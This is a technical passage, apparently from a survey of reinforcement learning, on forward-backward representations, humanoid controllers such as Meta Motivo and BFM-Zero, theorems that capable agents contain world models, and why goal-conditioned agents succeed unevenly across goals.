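The optimality proof applies only when the networks are exact, and in most environments networks of this kind cannot be exact. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved that an exact solution needs a code at least as long as the number of state-action pairs, which is infinite for a robot with continuous joint angles. They also proved that with any shorter code, the error in the predicted optimal value is arbitrarily large for some reward functions.

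This can happen in the chain. Suppose z holds only two numbers, the reward in A and the sum of the rewards in B and C. A reward of 1 in B and −1 in C then has the code (0, 0), the same as no reward at all. Going to B and stopping is worth 2, but the agent has no reason to do it. With rewards of 100 and −100, the code is still (0, 0), and the agent misses out on 200.

How much this matters in practice depends on which rewards people ask for. Li and colleagues describe the backward network as keeping the features that best summarise how states are connected over long periods. A short code should therefore capture broad differences, such as standing versus lying down, better than fine differences between states that the agent passes through in quick succession.

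It is also unclear whether forward-backward training converges. The forward network predicts where the policy will go, and the policy chooses the actions that the forward network rates most highly, so each changes as the other does. For a fixed policy, every update shrinks the error by a known factor, which guarantees that the estimates converge. Zheng and colleagues found that this argument fails for forward-backward training.

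Their alternative, one-step FB, learns the successor measure of a single fixed policy, the one that collected the data. Given a reward, the agent takes the action with the highest value, assuming it will follow the old policy afterwards. This is generalised policy improvement with only one known policy, and it can be too cautious. Suppose the data come from an agent that moved through the chain at random, and the rewards are 1 in B and −10 in C. Going right from A has a value of −5.3, because a random agent would probably soon enter C, while staying has a value of −1.8. The new policy therefore stays in A and gets no reward, although going to B and stopping there would have a value of 2.

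Despite this limitation, one-step FB scored 24% higher on average than the original method across ten simulated control domains. The original method aims for the best policy, which seems to have made its training unstable and hurt its scores on these benchmarks more than it helped.

### One humanoid and 45 rewards

Tirinzoni and colleagues used forward-backward representations to train Meta Motivo, a controller for a simulated human body. The body's state consists of 358 numbers, and the controller outputs a new 69-number action 30 times a second. Random exploration rarely produces useful experience with such an unstable body, so they added 8,902 motion-capture recordings, about 29 hours of people walking, dancing and making other everyday movements. The recordings contain positions but no actions or rewards.

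Another network, the discriminator, learns to tell the recorded movements from the agent's own, and the policy earns a bonus for movements that resemble the recordings. Training therefore balances the reward Meta Motivo is given against a fixed preference for moving like a person, so the agent doesn't purely maximise that reward.

The researchers tested Meta Motivo on 45 reward functions, 50 target poses, and motion tracking, using both the training motions and 990 held-out ones. For comparison, they trained a separate agent from scratch for each reward and each pose with TD3, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Meta Motivo averaged 61% of these agents' scores on the reward functions. It reached the target poses 48% of the time, while the TD3 agents almost always did. On both training and held-out motions, its tracking success rate was 83%, which was 88% of the best specialist's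 rate.

The researchers report that Meta Motivo achieves 73.4% of the specialists' performance overall. This figure averages seven measures, four of them for tracking, where Meta Motivo did best. If rewards, poses and tracking counted equally, it would be about 68%. But the specialists had large advantages. Each of the 95 TD3 agents had 30 million steps to learn one thing, while Meta Motivo had 30 million steps to learn everything. The researchers also took the best of five training runs for each TD3 agent but averaged the runs for Meta Motivo.

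The average for rewards hides large differences between types of movement:

| Type of reward | Number of rewards | Meta Motivo's score relative to single-reward agents |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 2 | 89% |
| Moving upright | 8 | 87% |
| Sitting, crouching, lying or doing the splits | 6 | 71% |
| Moving with the pelvis low | 4 | 67% |
| Raising the arms | 9 | 57% |
| Crawling | 8 | 48% |
| Rotating the body | 6 | 40% |
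| Jumping | 1 | 38% |
| Handstand | 1 | 16% |

Scores also varied within these groups. Meta Motivo scored 90% for holding a face-down crawling position but 8% for crawling forwards at the same height.

The results for poses were even more uneven. Meta Motivo always reached some poses, such as standing with the arms out or crouching, but failed every time on 16 of the 50, including every lying and sitting pose. The body could reach most of these, since the single-pose agents always reached 13 of the 16. Tirinzoni and colleagues attribute the weakness on ground movements to how far those movements are from the motion data. This can't simply mean the poses were new, because all 50 came from the motion-capture collection, and 38 of them came from recordings used in training.

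The scoring explains part of the contrast between rewards and poses. Meta Motivo scored about 70% on the rewards for lying down, which many postures can satisfy, but it never reached the specific lying poses, which specify every joint. On a measure that gives credit for getting close, it scored 0.61 out of 1 for lying on its front, so it was often near the pose without meeting the threshold for success.

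A single TD3 agent trained to reach any pose succeeded 44% of the time, slightly less often than Meta Motivo. Both did far worse than agents trained to reach only one pose, so the forward-backward method isn't the main reason for the shortfall on poses either.

A larger network narrowed the gap. When Meta Motivo's network grew from 25 million to 288 million parameters and used an architecture better suited to deep networks, its score on rewards rose from 61% to 72% of the single-reward agents' scores, and its success rate on poses rose from 48% to 66%. Its success rate on tracking barely changed, but it followed the motions more closely, with its score on a distance measure that tolerates small timing errors rising from 80% to about 97% of the best specialist's. The larger model had the same kind of training, so at least some of the original model's failures came from its network.

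The scores also don't measure how human-like the movement is, which people care about. Fifty evaluators watched clips of Meta Motivo and the single-reward TD3 agents attempting the same tasks. For the 45 rewards, they judged that both did what the reward intended about equally often. They rated Meta Motivo as more human-like in 83% of cases and the single-reward agents in 4%. A reward for moving forward at a certain speed doesn't specify how to move, and the single-reward agents often scored more by moving unnaturally. A score of 61% therefore does not mean that Meta Motivo failed to do 39% of what people wanted.

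### Planning at run time

An agent can plan once it receives the reward function, instead of preparing policies in advance. It needs a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Before each move, the agent tries many sequences of actions in the model, scores the results with the reward function, and takes the first action of a sequence that scores well. Because the agent uses the reward function itself and not an encoding of it, no information about the reward is lost.

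Tirinzoni and colleagues compared Meta Motivo with a planner called MPPI, which used the simulator as its model, so its predictions were perfect. The planner averaged 72% of the single-reward agents' scores, against 61% for the original Meta Motivo. But it took at least 30 minutes to complete a 300-step episode, or ten seconds of movement. Meta Motivo took 12 seconds, mostly to score sample states with the new reward and compute z, while running the policy took two seconds.

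The planner's results were uneven too. It matched the single-reward agents at moving upright but scored only 36% as high as they did at raising the arms and 1% as high at the handstand. Even with a perfect model of the world, an agent can still do poorly on some goals if it can't search far enough through the possible actions.

A real robot has no perfect simulator of itself. When the researchers gave MPPI a learned model instead of a perfect simulator, its score on a set of nine standing and walking rewards fell to 3%. They believe it tried sequences of actions unlike anything in the model's training data, and small prediction errors built up from step to step. Diffuser, a planner that favours sequences resembling its data, did better, with 33% across all 45 rewards, but needed about five hours per episode. Meta Motivo's precomputed policies were faster and scored higher than the other methods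 that had to learn about the world from experience.

### From the simulator to a real robot

Li and colleagues used Meta Motivo's training method for BFM-Zero, their controller for a real humanoid robot. They trained it in simulation on 40 recordings of human motion, each several minutes long. During training, they randomly varied properties such as the robot's mass and the floor's friction to prepare the policy for a real body that differs from the simulated one. They also penalised movements that could damage the hardware.

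To measure how much these changes hurt performance, the researchers compared BFM-Zero with an idealised version that had access to the full state and an unvarying simulator. BFM-Zero was 2.5% worse at tracking motions, 11% worse at reaching poses and 26% worse at maximising rewards. They suggest that the loss was largest on rewards because many of their reward functions give no reward unless the robot gets things almost exactly right, and because the varied training data may make it harder to infer a good z.

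On the physical robot, a single trained network reached poses, followed rewards and tracked motions, including dances and sports. These tests were mostly demonstrations, so they show that the approach works on real hardware but not how often it fails. They also show that a code stands for a policy rather than a fixed sequence of movements. The researchers pushed the robot, kicked it and dragged it to the ground while it stood with its arms out in a T-pose. The code stayed the same, but the robot took recovery steps or stood up again and then returned to the pose.

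### When the code is the problem

An agent can have the skill a reward requires and still fail because it computes the wrong z. In practice, it estimates z from a sample of states, and a small sample can miss a rare reward. If one state in 10,000 earns a reward, a sample of 1,000 states will include no rewarded states about 90% of the time. The estimate of z is then zero and carries no information about the goal.

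Li and colleagues saw a milder form of this. When they inferred the code for the same reward several times from different samples, they got different policies. For one of two rewards they examined closely, a few of these policies scored very badly. For a reward that asked the robot to raise its arms, the robot did so in different but valid ways depending on the code.

Better codes can often be found without retraining. In one test, Li and colleagues changed the friction of the floor, then searched for a better sequence of codes for a leap. The new sequence reduced the tracking error by about 29%. That search needed repeated trials in a simulator, but the method in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) needs only recorded data. The forward and backward networks already predict how often a policy will visit each recorded state. The agent weights the recorded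 rewards by these predictions to estimate how well the policy for any z would do, then adjusts z to improve the estimate. It also penalises policies that would stray too far from the data, where the predictions are unreliable.

This search improved results on several benchmarks, including a simulated humanoid, without changing the trained networks. A low zero-shot score is therefore a lower bound on what the network can do for a goal, because it may contain a much better policy that the formula for z does not select.

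### A new reward in a new world

The successor measure is valid for any reward, but only in the environment where the agent learned it. It becomes unreliable when actions have different effects, like the corridor rule that failed once the left and right commands were swapped.

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a grid of coloured cells, where each cell gives its own reward and shuffling the cells creates a new environment. The zero-shot agents adapted to new rewards in a fixed environment. But when they were trained on several environments, their performance collapsed, because they could not identify which one they were in and learned a kind of average over all of them.

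The researchers reduced the problem by adding a network that infers how the current environment behaves from the agent's recent steps. The same effect was smaller on a simulated humanoid with varying wind and gravity. Training under varied conditions raised the average joint-position error from 117 to 133 in conditions like those in training, and adding the inference network lowered it to 122. These agents can therefore accept a new reward as an input, but they need extra components to cope with a new environment.

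### Objectives that no reward function can express

Even a perfect forward-backward agent can only pursue objectives that can be written as a reward function on states and actions. In *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) point out that some reasonable objectives can't be written this way. One is pure exploration, which requires the agent to spread its time as evenly as possible over everything it could do. Another is matching a given distribution, such as spending 70% of the time in one room and 30% in another.

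Their counterexample has one state and two actions. If the agent takes the first action with probability p, its average reward is

p r₁ + (1 − p) r₂

This is a straight line in p. If the rewards differ, the best choice is to take the better action every time, and if they are equal, every value of p is equally good. Pure exploration requires p = ½ to be the unique best choice, but no pair of rewards makes it so. A measure of evenness such as entropy, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), peaks at ½, but it depends on how often the agent takes each action overall, so it can't be a sum of separate rewards.

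A standard forward-backward agent may not contain the policy required for such an objective, because it usually learns policies that take a single best action in each state. Bagatella and colleagues add a bonus for randomness during training, so that the family includes policies that choose among actions at random. The length of the code z controls how random the policy is. A code of zero gives a uniformly random policy, and a code with a length close to 1 gives an almost deterministic one. Bagatella and colleagues prove that, with exact training, this family contains a policy arbitrarily close to the best for any objective that varies smoothly with how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. No simple formula gives the code for that policy, so the agent has to search through the codes at test time.

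Objectives that depend on history cause a related difficulty. Rewarding an agent for opening door B only after door A requires a state that records whether it has already opened door A. Rewarding it for visiting places that are new in the current episode requires a record of where it has been, and Grigsby and colleagues give their agent a memory for this reason. An ordinary reward function could express these goals if the state included such records, but the agent would have to be trained with them from the start. The choice of state therefore limits which goals a user can specify later, however well the agent has learned to maximise rewards.

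## What must an agent know to succeed at many different goals?

A forward-backward agent learns where its actions lead because its designers explicitly trained it to do so. Most other agents learn only to choose good actions, and it isn't obvious that this requires knowing how the world works. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that it doesn't, because the world is its own best model and an agent can keep sensing it and reacting.

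*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the good regulator theorem of 1970 establishes only that, under strong assumptions, a good controller always takes the same action in the same state. The theorem had seemed to prove that anything able to control a system must be a model of that system. But a controller that always goes right in a corridor also takes the same action in the same state, and it isn't a model of the corridor.

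Richens and colleagues proved that if a goal-conditioned agent succeeds often enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct the transition function, which gives the probability of every next state after every action. They call an approximation of this function a world model.

### Composite goals and failure rates

The theorem covers goals built from simple conditions on the state, the action or both. A sub-goal requires one of these conditions to hold now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of sub-goals to meet in order. A composite goal offers one or more sequential goals as alternatives, and the agent succeeds if it completes any of them. For example, a cleaning robot may have to clean the kitchen and the living room, in either order, and then return to its charger. Each order is a separate sequential goal.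 The depth n of a composite goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest alternative, so the robot's goal has a depth of 3.

The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible policy for the same goal:

probability of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best achievable probability

If the best policy would repair a faulty machine 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must repair it at least 54% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard on every composite goal up to depth n, although the proof uses only a small subset of these goals.

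The environment must have a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent must see the full state, the transition probabilities must stay constant, and it must be possible to get from any state to any other. The agent must also be deterministic, always choosing the same action for the same history and goal. There are no assumptions about its architecture, its training or whether it plans.

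### A bet that reveals a probability

Suppose the floor of the five-cell corridor is slippery, so that stepping right from cell 3 reaches cell 4 with an unknown probability P and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The agent starts in cell 1, and an experimenter gives it a composite goal with two alternatives:

- Step left first. Then try stepping right from cell 3 ten times, reaching cell 4 at most k times.
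- Step right first. Then try stepping right from cell 3 ten times, reaching cell 4 more than k times.

The agent's first step commits it to one of these bets. After that it has little left to decide. It can always get back to cell 3 for another attempt and there is no deadline, so its chance of winning depends only on P. If P is 0.7, the chances are as follows:

| k | Cell 4 at most k times | Cell 4 more than k times | Better first step |
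|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

An optimal agent switches its first step when k reaches 7, so the experimenter can infer that P is close to 7/10. The experimenter needs only the agent's first step for each k, and the agent never has to carry out the attempts.

An imperfect agent can switch in the wrong place, but not by much. With δ = 0.1, it may take the worse bet only if that bet's chance of winning is at least 90% of the better one's. The two bets are never that close here, so the agent must still switch at 7. With δ = 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8.

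Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole transition function. Richens and colleagues compare this with planning, which finds a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, which finds a goal from a model and a policy. Their algorithm finds a model from a policy and its goals.

### How accurate the model must be

The difference between the true probability P and the estimate P̂ is at most

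|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Each attempt uses two sub-goals, one for taking the action in the right state and one for the outcome, and the opening step uses one more. A depth of 51 therefore allows 25 attempts. The formula gives these limits:

| Failure rate δ | Depth n | Largest error if P = 0.5 | Largest error if P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51 | 0.105 | 0.021 |
| 0.1 | 501 | 0.033 | 0.007 |
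| 0.9 | 51 | 0.316 | 0.063 |
| 0.9 | 501 | 0.100 | 0.020 |

An agent that loses 90% of the achievable success probability on goals of depth 501 must know about as much as one that loses 10% at depth 51. For any fixed fraction lost, δ, below 1, the possible error in the agent's model shrinks towards zero as the goals get longer, so even a fairly unreliable agent needs an accurate model if it can handle very long goals.

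The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. When P is 0.01, an error of 0.021 is about twice the probability. With δ = 0.1, reducing the error to a tenth of the true probability would take a depth of about 22,000. The guarantee is weaker because an optimal agent's bets can be the same for different small probabilities. An event with a probability below about 2.7% will most likely not happen at all in 25 attempts, so the agent always bets on the lower count, whether P is 2%, 1% or 0.

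Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent doesn't need to learn some low-probability transitions. But an agent that must handle every composite goal can't ignore rare events altogether. A goal could let the agent pursue either of two rare events, one ten times as likely as the other, and choosing the less likely one would mean a failure rate of 0.9.

### Agents with only immediate goals

The formula sets no limit on the error when n is 1, and a second theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that no limit is possible for agents that only look one step ahead. If an agent is optimal for every goal it must achieve with its next action, but has no guaranteed skill at goals that take longer, its policy is compatible with any value from 0 to 1 for any individual transition probability.

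To reach cell 4 from cell 3 in one step, the agent only needs to know that going right works better than going left. That could be true whether going right succeeds 20% or 90% of the time. The proof uses a more extreme case, in which every action has the same effect. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the probabilities cannot be inferred from the agent's choices.

In the longer bets, the best choice depends on how often something will happen over many attempts, so knowing which action is best is no longer enough.

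### Agents that fail at some goals

Real agents don't keep their failure rate below a fixed limit on every goal. Meta Motivo, for example, never reached some of its target poses. If an agent has a failure rate of 1 on even one of the relevant goals, the theorem guarantees nothing about its model.

Richens and colleagues therefore tested a simplified version of their algorithm on agents that broke this assumption. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of experience. Every agent had a failure rate of 1 on some goals at every depth tested, yet the algorithm still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error:

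| Steps of experience | Average error at depth 10 | At depth 50 | At depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Longer goals barely helped when the agent had little experience, presumably because it had little knowledge to recover. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times on average. Estimating a probability of 0.2 directly from 100 attempts would give an average error of about 0.03. By that comparison, the algorithm recovered nearly everything the best-trained agents had learned.

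An agent with good knowledge can still fail completely on some goals because long goals magnify small errors. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.3 but the agent estimates it at 0.27. The agent can bet on the event happening 50 times in a row or on it not happening 200 times in a row. It will choose the second bet, although the first is nearly 70,000 times as likely to win. Its failure rate on this goal is then almost exactly 1, but even a perfect agent would almost never achieve the goal.

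The experiment tests whether the algorithm can still recover an agent's world model from its choices alone when the agent's competence is uneven. All the agents learned an explicit model and planned with it, so the experiment doesn't show that agents develop world models without being designed to.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proved that agents must know roughly how their environment's transitions work to succeed at many goals, using a limit on their average failure rate rather than their worst one. The bound on the average error in that knowledge has one main part that shrinks as the number of attempts grows and another proportional to the average failure rate. Longer goals don't reduce the second part. An agent could be completely wrong about a few transitions without raising its average failure rate much, and more attempts wouldn't correct that.

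Nayebi's proof also covers agents that choose at random, as does a separate extension by Cifuentes (2026), *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. Cifuentes keeps the worst-case limit but requires δ to be below ½. This is because an agent that tosses a coin for its first step wins half the time on every bet described above, so its failure rate is never more than ½, but nothing can be learned from its choices. Cifuentes's limit on the error is also looser than the one for a deterministic agent, at about 0.19 compared with 0.105 for P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 25 attempts.

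Another of Cifuentes's results reduces the range of goals the agent must handle. A bet on 25 attempts, written out in full, has about 34 million alternatives, one for every possible order of successes and failures. Cifuentes showed that, for a deterministic agent, goals with only two alternatives, such as a run of successes or a longer run of failures, are enough. The error also shrinks faster as these goals get longer.

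### Containing a model and using it

The transition probabilities don't depend on the goal, so if an agent must know them to pursue many long goals well, some of the knowledge in its policy isn't specific to any goal. This fits the orthogonality thesis as far as knowledge is concerned, and is a reason to expect skill at one set of goals to help with another. Richens and colleagues go further and argue that an agent can't master certain sets of simple tasks without learning enough to generalise, in principle, to any task.

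The theorem shows that competence requires knowledge, but having that knowledge isn't enough. An agent must also plan how to act on its model, and a planner can fail even with perfect knowledge, as the MPPI planner did on the humanoid's handstand.

The theorem also does not show that the agent uses a model to choose its actions. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that they proved only that the policy encodes one. Suppose an agent is just a list of the right action for every history and goal. If the list is correct, the experimenter can recover the transition probabilities from it, so the list contains a world model in the theorem's sense, even though the agent never predicts anything.

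The same example shows that the knowledge need not be in one place. An agent made of many separate policies and a switch could pass the test, with each policy containing the answers for its own goals. So the theorem establishes only that the whole system must contain certain information, not that one shared capability serves all the goals. The method doesn't examine a network's internal structure, so it can't show whether the network stores that information once and reuses it.

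Richens and colleagues also conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. "Model-free" usually describes a training method that doesn't explicitly learn to predict the next state. The theorem allows for such methods, but it implies that any agent they produce with the required competence will have learned the transition probabilities. Learning to act well over long periods is therefore at least as hard as learning how the environment behaves.

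### When the agent can't see the full state

The original theorem requires the agent to see the full state, which the physical humanoid in BFM-Zero couldn't do. Cifuentes proved that the result for random choices still holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or even when every state looks the same to it. The last case is surprising because the agent can't tell which state it is in.

This is because the bets require almost no navigation skill. There is no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually make all 25 attempts. It only has to get the first step right, which requires knowing P. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without realising it. If they referred only to the agent's observations, an agent that sees the same thing everywhere could be optimal without knowing P at all.

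Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick. This limitation matters because most of the agents described so far learn from discounted rewards, which favour speed.

Nayebi uses bets on future observations instead of goals about hidden states. In each bet, the agent predicts whether a given sequence of actions will produce a certain observation. Suppose two rooms look identical, but opening the door reveals a corridor 90% of the time in one and 10% of the time in the other. If the agent's memory doesn't distinguish the routes to the two rooms, it must make the same bet in both, so it will do badly in at least one. A low average failure rate therefore requires a memory that distinguishes such histories.

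These simple bets don't reveal the agent's probability estimates, because the right bet is the same whether the chance of a corridor is 60% or 90%. To find the estimate, the experimenter can offer the agent a choice between betting on the corridor and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, then vary that chance. The agent's estimate is the chance at which it switches. Nayebi concludes that what an agent must know depends on which goals it has to achieve, since no result of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

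Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, similarly conclude that in environments that restart after each episode, an agent that is optimal for a rich enough set of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations. Their argument relies on restarts, which let the experimenter recreate the same history and test the agent's choices repeatedly. Approximate restarts add only a small error and greatly reduce the data needed.

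### When the environment itself is unknown

An agent may see its full state and still not know which environment it is in. For example, the corridor's left and right commands may be swapped. An agent in cell 3 heading for cell 5 needs opposite commands in the two versions, but the cell looks the same in both, so the agent has to remember which way its earlier commands moved it.

In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) considered two environments that require different actions in a state that every good policy passes through. They proved that an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must reach that state with different memories in each environment. The zero-shot agents that Grigsby and colleagues trained on several grids lacked the ability to form these different memories.

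An agent can remember which environment it is in without having a full model of it. To choose the right command in the corridor, the agent only has to remember whether the commands are swapped, not how slippery the floor is. Yamin and colleagues show that a fuller model can be recovered if the agent's memory also contains enough information to predict its success at additional goals that test the immediate results of each action.

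Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. Richens and colleagues argue that an agent facing only new goals, and not a changed environment, can manage without some of this causal knowledge.

Suppose a room's state includes its temperature and the reading on a thermometer, and turning on a heater raises both. An agent that can predict this can plan for any goal involving either number, without knowing whether the temperature determines the reading or the reverse. If someone then holds the thermometer in a warm hand, only an agent that knows the temperature determines the reading will realise that the room hasn't become warmer.

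## Why does the same policy reach some goals and fail at others?

Most trained agents fall well short of the standard in Richens and colleagues' theorem, which limits the failure rate on every goal. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that shows how unevenly they perform across goals. An agent learns from a fixed set of recordings of a simulated robot, without acting for itself. The researchers then test the same trained network on five goals, each with its own starting state.

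Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, compared 13 methods on this benchmark. These are three of their results, as success rates averaged over four training runs:

| Task and method | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 | Goal 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a point through a large maze (IVL) | 94% | 0% | 100% | 3% | 44% | 48% |
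| Arranging two cubes with a robot arm (DCRL) | 84% | 81% | 73% | 2% | 29% | 54% |
| Arranging three cubes, seen through a camera (FBC) | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

IVL learns a value function and then imitates the recorded actions that increased the value most. FBC only imitates the recordings. DCRL is Jeon and Lee's own method.

The cube goals require different kinds of rearrangement. With three cubes, the first goal is to move one cube, and the others are to move all three, unstack cubes, rotate the cubes through each other's positions, and build a stack. With two cubes, the second goal is to move both, and the benchmark's harder arrangements include swaps and stacks. To swap two cubes, the arm must first put one down away from its target, which brings the cubes no closer to their final arrangement.

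The maze results are more puzzling, because all five goals are positions in the same maze. The unevenness also appears in Park and colleagues' tests, where their own version of IVL scored 76%, 0%, 98%, 0% and 53% on the same goals. Goal 2 is achievable, since QRL reached it every time in those tests. QRL is a method whose network can only represent distances that obey the triangle inequality (going from A to C is never longer than going via B). But QRL reached goal 3, which IVL almost always reached, only 40% of the time, so no single ranking of these goals from easy to hard holds for both methods. The implementation also matters, since QRL averaged 86% in this maze for Park and colleagues but only 7% for Jeon and Lee.

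### Long journeys

The simplest reason a policy fails at some goals is that they are farther away. If an agent takes the right step 99% of the time and can't recover from a wrong one, it completes a journey of 100 steps 37% of the time and a journey of 500 steps less than 1% of the time. The longest humanoid journeys in OGBench take about 3,000 steps. To complete one of those half the time, an agent that can't recover from a wrong step would have to take the right one 99.977% of the time.

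Success falls as goals get farther away. The contrastive method of Eysenbach and colleagues steered a four-legged robot to its goals 95% of the time in a medium-sized maze, 83% in a large one and 16% in a giant one. HIQL, which uses one policy to choose nearby waypoints and another to reach them, fell only from 96% in the medium maze to 65% in the giant one. However, each maze came with the same amount of recorded data, a million steps, so the agents also had less data on each part of the giant maze.

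The 99% calculation is too pessimistic for an agent that can correct its mistakes. With a billion steps of recordings, DCRL reached 93% of its goals in the giant humanoid maze. It reached only 37% when arranging four cubes, even though those episodes are much shorter. Jeon and Lee point out that episode length therefore can't be the only thing that makes the cube task hard.

The calculation can also be too optimistic. In a simulated kitchen-like scene called CALVIN, DCRL had to open a drawer, turn on a light bulb, move a slider and turn on an LED, in that order, using camera images. It completed at least one of these subtasks in 72% of runs, two in 32%, three in 8% and all four in 1%. If each subtask had been as reliable as the first, it would have completed all four in 27% of runs. The later subtasks may be harder, or the agent may have reached them in situations that the recordings rarely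 show.

### Errors in distant values

Distant goals are also harder to learn about. Methods based on Q-learning estimate the value of a distant goal from the values of nearer ones. When they learn one step at a time, the estimate for a goal 1,000 steps away depends on the estimate for 999 steps, which depends on the one for 998, and so on. An error anywhere in this chain can spread to every estimate beyond it.

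Choosing the option that looks best makes the errors worse. Suppose two routes to a goal both take 100 steps, and the network estimates 90 steps for one and 110 for the other. The errors average to zero, but an update that picks the lower estimate records 90. If this happens repeatedly along the chain, the network ends up estimating that distant goals are much closer than they are.

Discounting also makes distant goals harder to reach. With γ = 0.99, goals 10 and 11 steps away have values of 0.904 and 0.895, while goals 500 and 501 steps away have values of 0.00657 and 0.00650. To tell which of two neighbouring positions is closer to the distant goal, the network must detect a difference of less than 0.0001. For their longest tasks, Jeon and Lee set γ to 0.999, which makes this difference about ten times larger.

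Transitive RL (TRL) shortens the chain by splitting a recorded journey at an intermediate state. The value of a goal d steps away is γ^d, so the value of the whole journey is the product of the values of its two parts. But TRL picks the split at random, so an unlucky series of splits can still produce a long chain. It also favours higher estimates, which brings back the bias towards routes that only look short.

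Divide-and-Conquer RL (DCRL) always splits the journey at its midpoint, then splits each half the same way until it reaches single steps, whose value is known to be γ. It trains the network on single steps first, then on pairs of steps, and so on up to the full journey. A journey of 1,024 steps needs ten levels of estimates, while one-step learning needs a chain of 1,023. Because the split is fixed, DCRL doesn't have to choose between noisy estimates.

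This gives only the length of the route the recording took, which may be a long detour. DCRL therefore has a second kind of update that favours shorter routes. It looks a fixed number of steps ahead in one recording and adds the estimated distance from there to a goal that may come from another recording.

Jeon and Lee measured the errors on an artificial line of up to 2,048 states, where they knew every true distance. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. For states at least half the line apart, a standard method that looked 64 steps ahead was wrong by an average of 9.1 steps on the longest line. DCRL's error stayed roughly flat as the line grew, and was 1.8 steps on a line of 1,024 states. Without the short-to-long ordering, its error on the longest line also rose to 9.1 steps.

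Even an error of nine steps in more than a thousand can make an agent in a maze turn the wrong way. The agent chooses between neighbouring positions whose true distances to the goal differ by only a step or two, so it can choose wrongly if its errors vary by more than that from one position to the next. When Jeon and Lee reversed the order of learning in the giant humanoid maze, so that the network trained on long journeys before short ones, success fell from 93% to 18%.

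### Goals that no single recording reaches

Suppose the recordings from the five-cell corridor show one agent walking from cell 1 to cell 3 and another walking from cell 3 to cell 5. Together they cover the whole route from cell 1 to cell 5, but neither does alone. Park and colleagues call combining them "goal stitching".

To test it, they made a second set of recordings for each maze, in which no journey covered more than four cells. An agent might have to join up to eight of them to reach a test goal. In the large maze with the four-legged robot, the number of recorded steps and the test goals stayed the same, but success rates fell sharply:

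| Method | Long recordings | Short recordings |
|---|---|---|
| HIQL | 91% | 67% |
| Contrastive | 83% | 11% |
| QRL | 75% | 18% |
| IQL | 34% | 7% |

The contrastive method did badly because it learns which states follow which within a single recording, so it gets no positive examples that link the start of one recording to the end of another. Hindsight relabelling has the same limitation if it takes all its substitute goals from the same recording. IQL, a relative of Q-learning, can in principle pass values from one recording to another, but it also did badly, so a network evidently may not learn to combine recordings even when the method allows it.

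Policies can also learn to join parts of different recordings when training doesn't explicitly require it. Park and colleagues found that policies for manipulating objects usually worked better when each training goal came from later in the same recording, even though the test goals required such combinations. They find this rather unsatisfying because it depends entirely on the seemingly "magical" ability of neural networks to generalise.

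### Goals missing from the data

An agent can join recordings only if together they cover the necessary states. Park and colleagues tested the effect of coverage by varying the random noise in the actions of the controller that made the recordings. An agent trained on recordings with the right amount of noise picked up and placed a single cube 99% of the time, compared with 6% for an agent trained on recordings without noise. The noiseless recordings show a more skilful controller but cover fewer situations, so an agent that makes a small mistake may end up in a state it has never seen.

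Training data can't always cover every situation an agent might face. In one OGBench task, a robot arm plays the puzzle game Lights Out on a grid of buttons, where pressing a button changes its own colour and that of the buttons next to it. A grid of four by six buttons has 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, colour patterns. The standard recordings contain five million steps, so they can include less than a third of the patterns. For the rest, the agent has to work out what each button does from the patterns it has seen. At least one of the test goals requires 24 presses.

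Agents that gather their own experience also have no successes to learn from when they never reach a goal. For example, in Matthews and colleagues' Craftax results, most methods rarely reached many of the harder goals. The network that learned to collect coal only with the help of LEO's successes had always been able to represent the skill but had lacked examples of it.

### Goal codes that merge different goals

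Many agents convert a goal into a short code before acting on it, and the code can lose information the agent needs. For example, forward-backward agents can give two different reward functions the same code. Different target states can also end up with the same code.

HIQL's code for a waypoint depends on both the current state and the waypoint, and the network learns it mainly to predict values. In cell 3 of the corridor, goals 1 and 5 both have a value of 0.81 because each is two steps away. A code that keeps only what is needed to predict the value could be the same for both goals. The value function would still be perfect, but the policy would have no information about whether to go left to goal 1 or right to goal 5.

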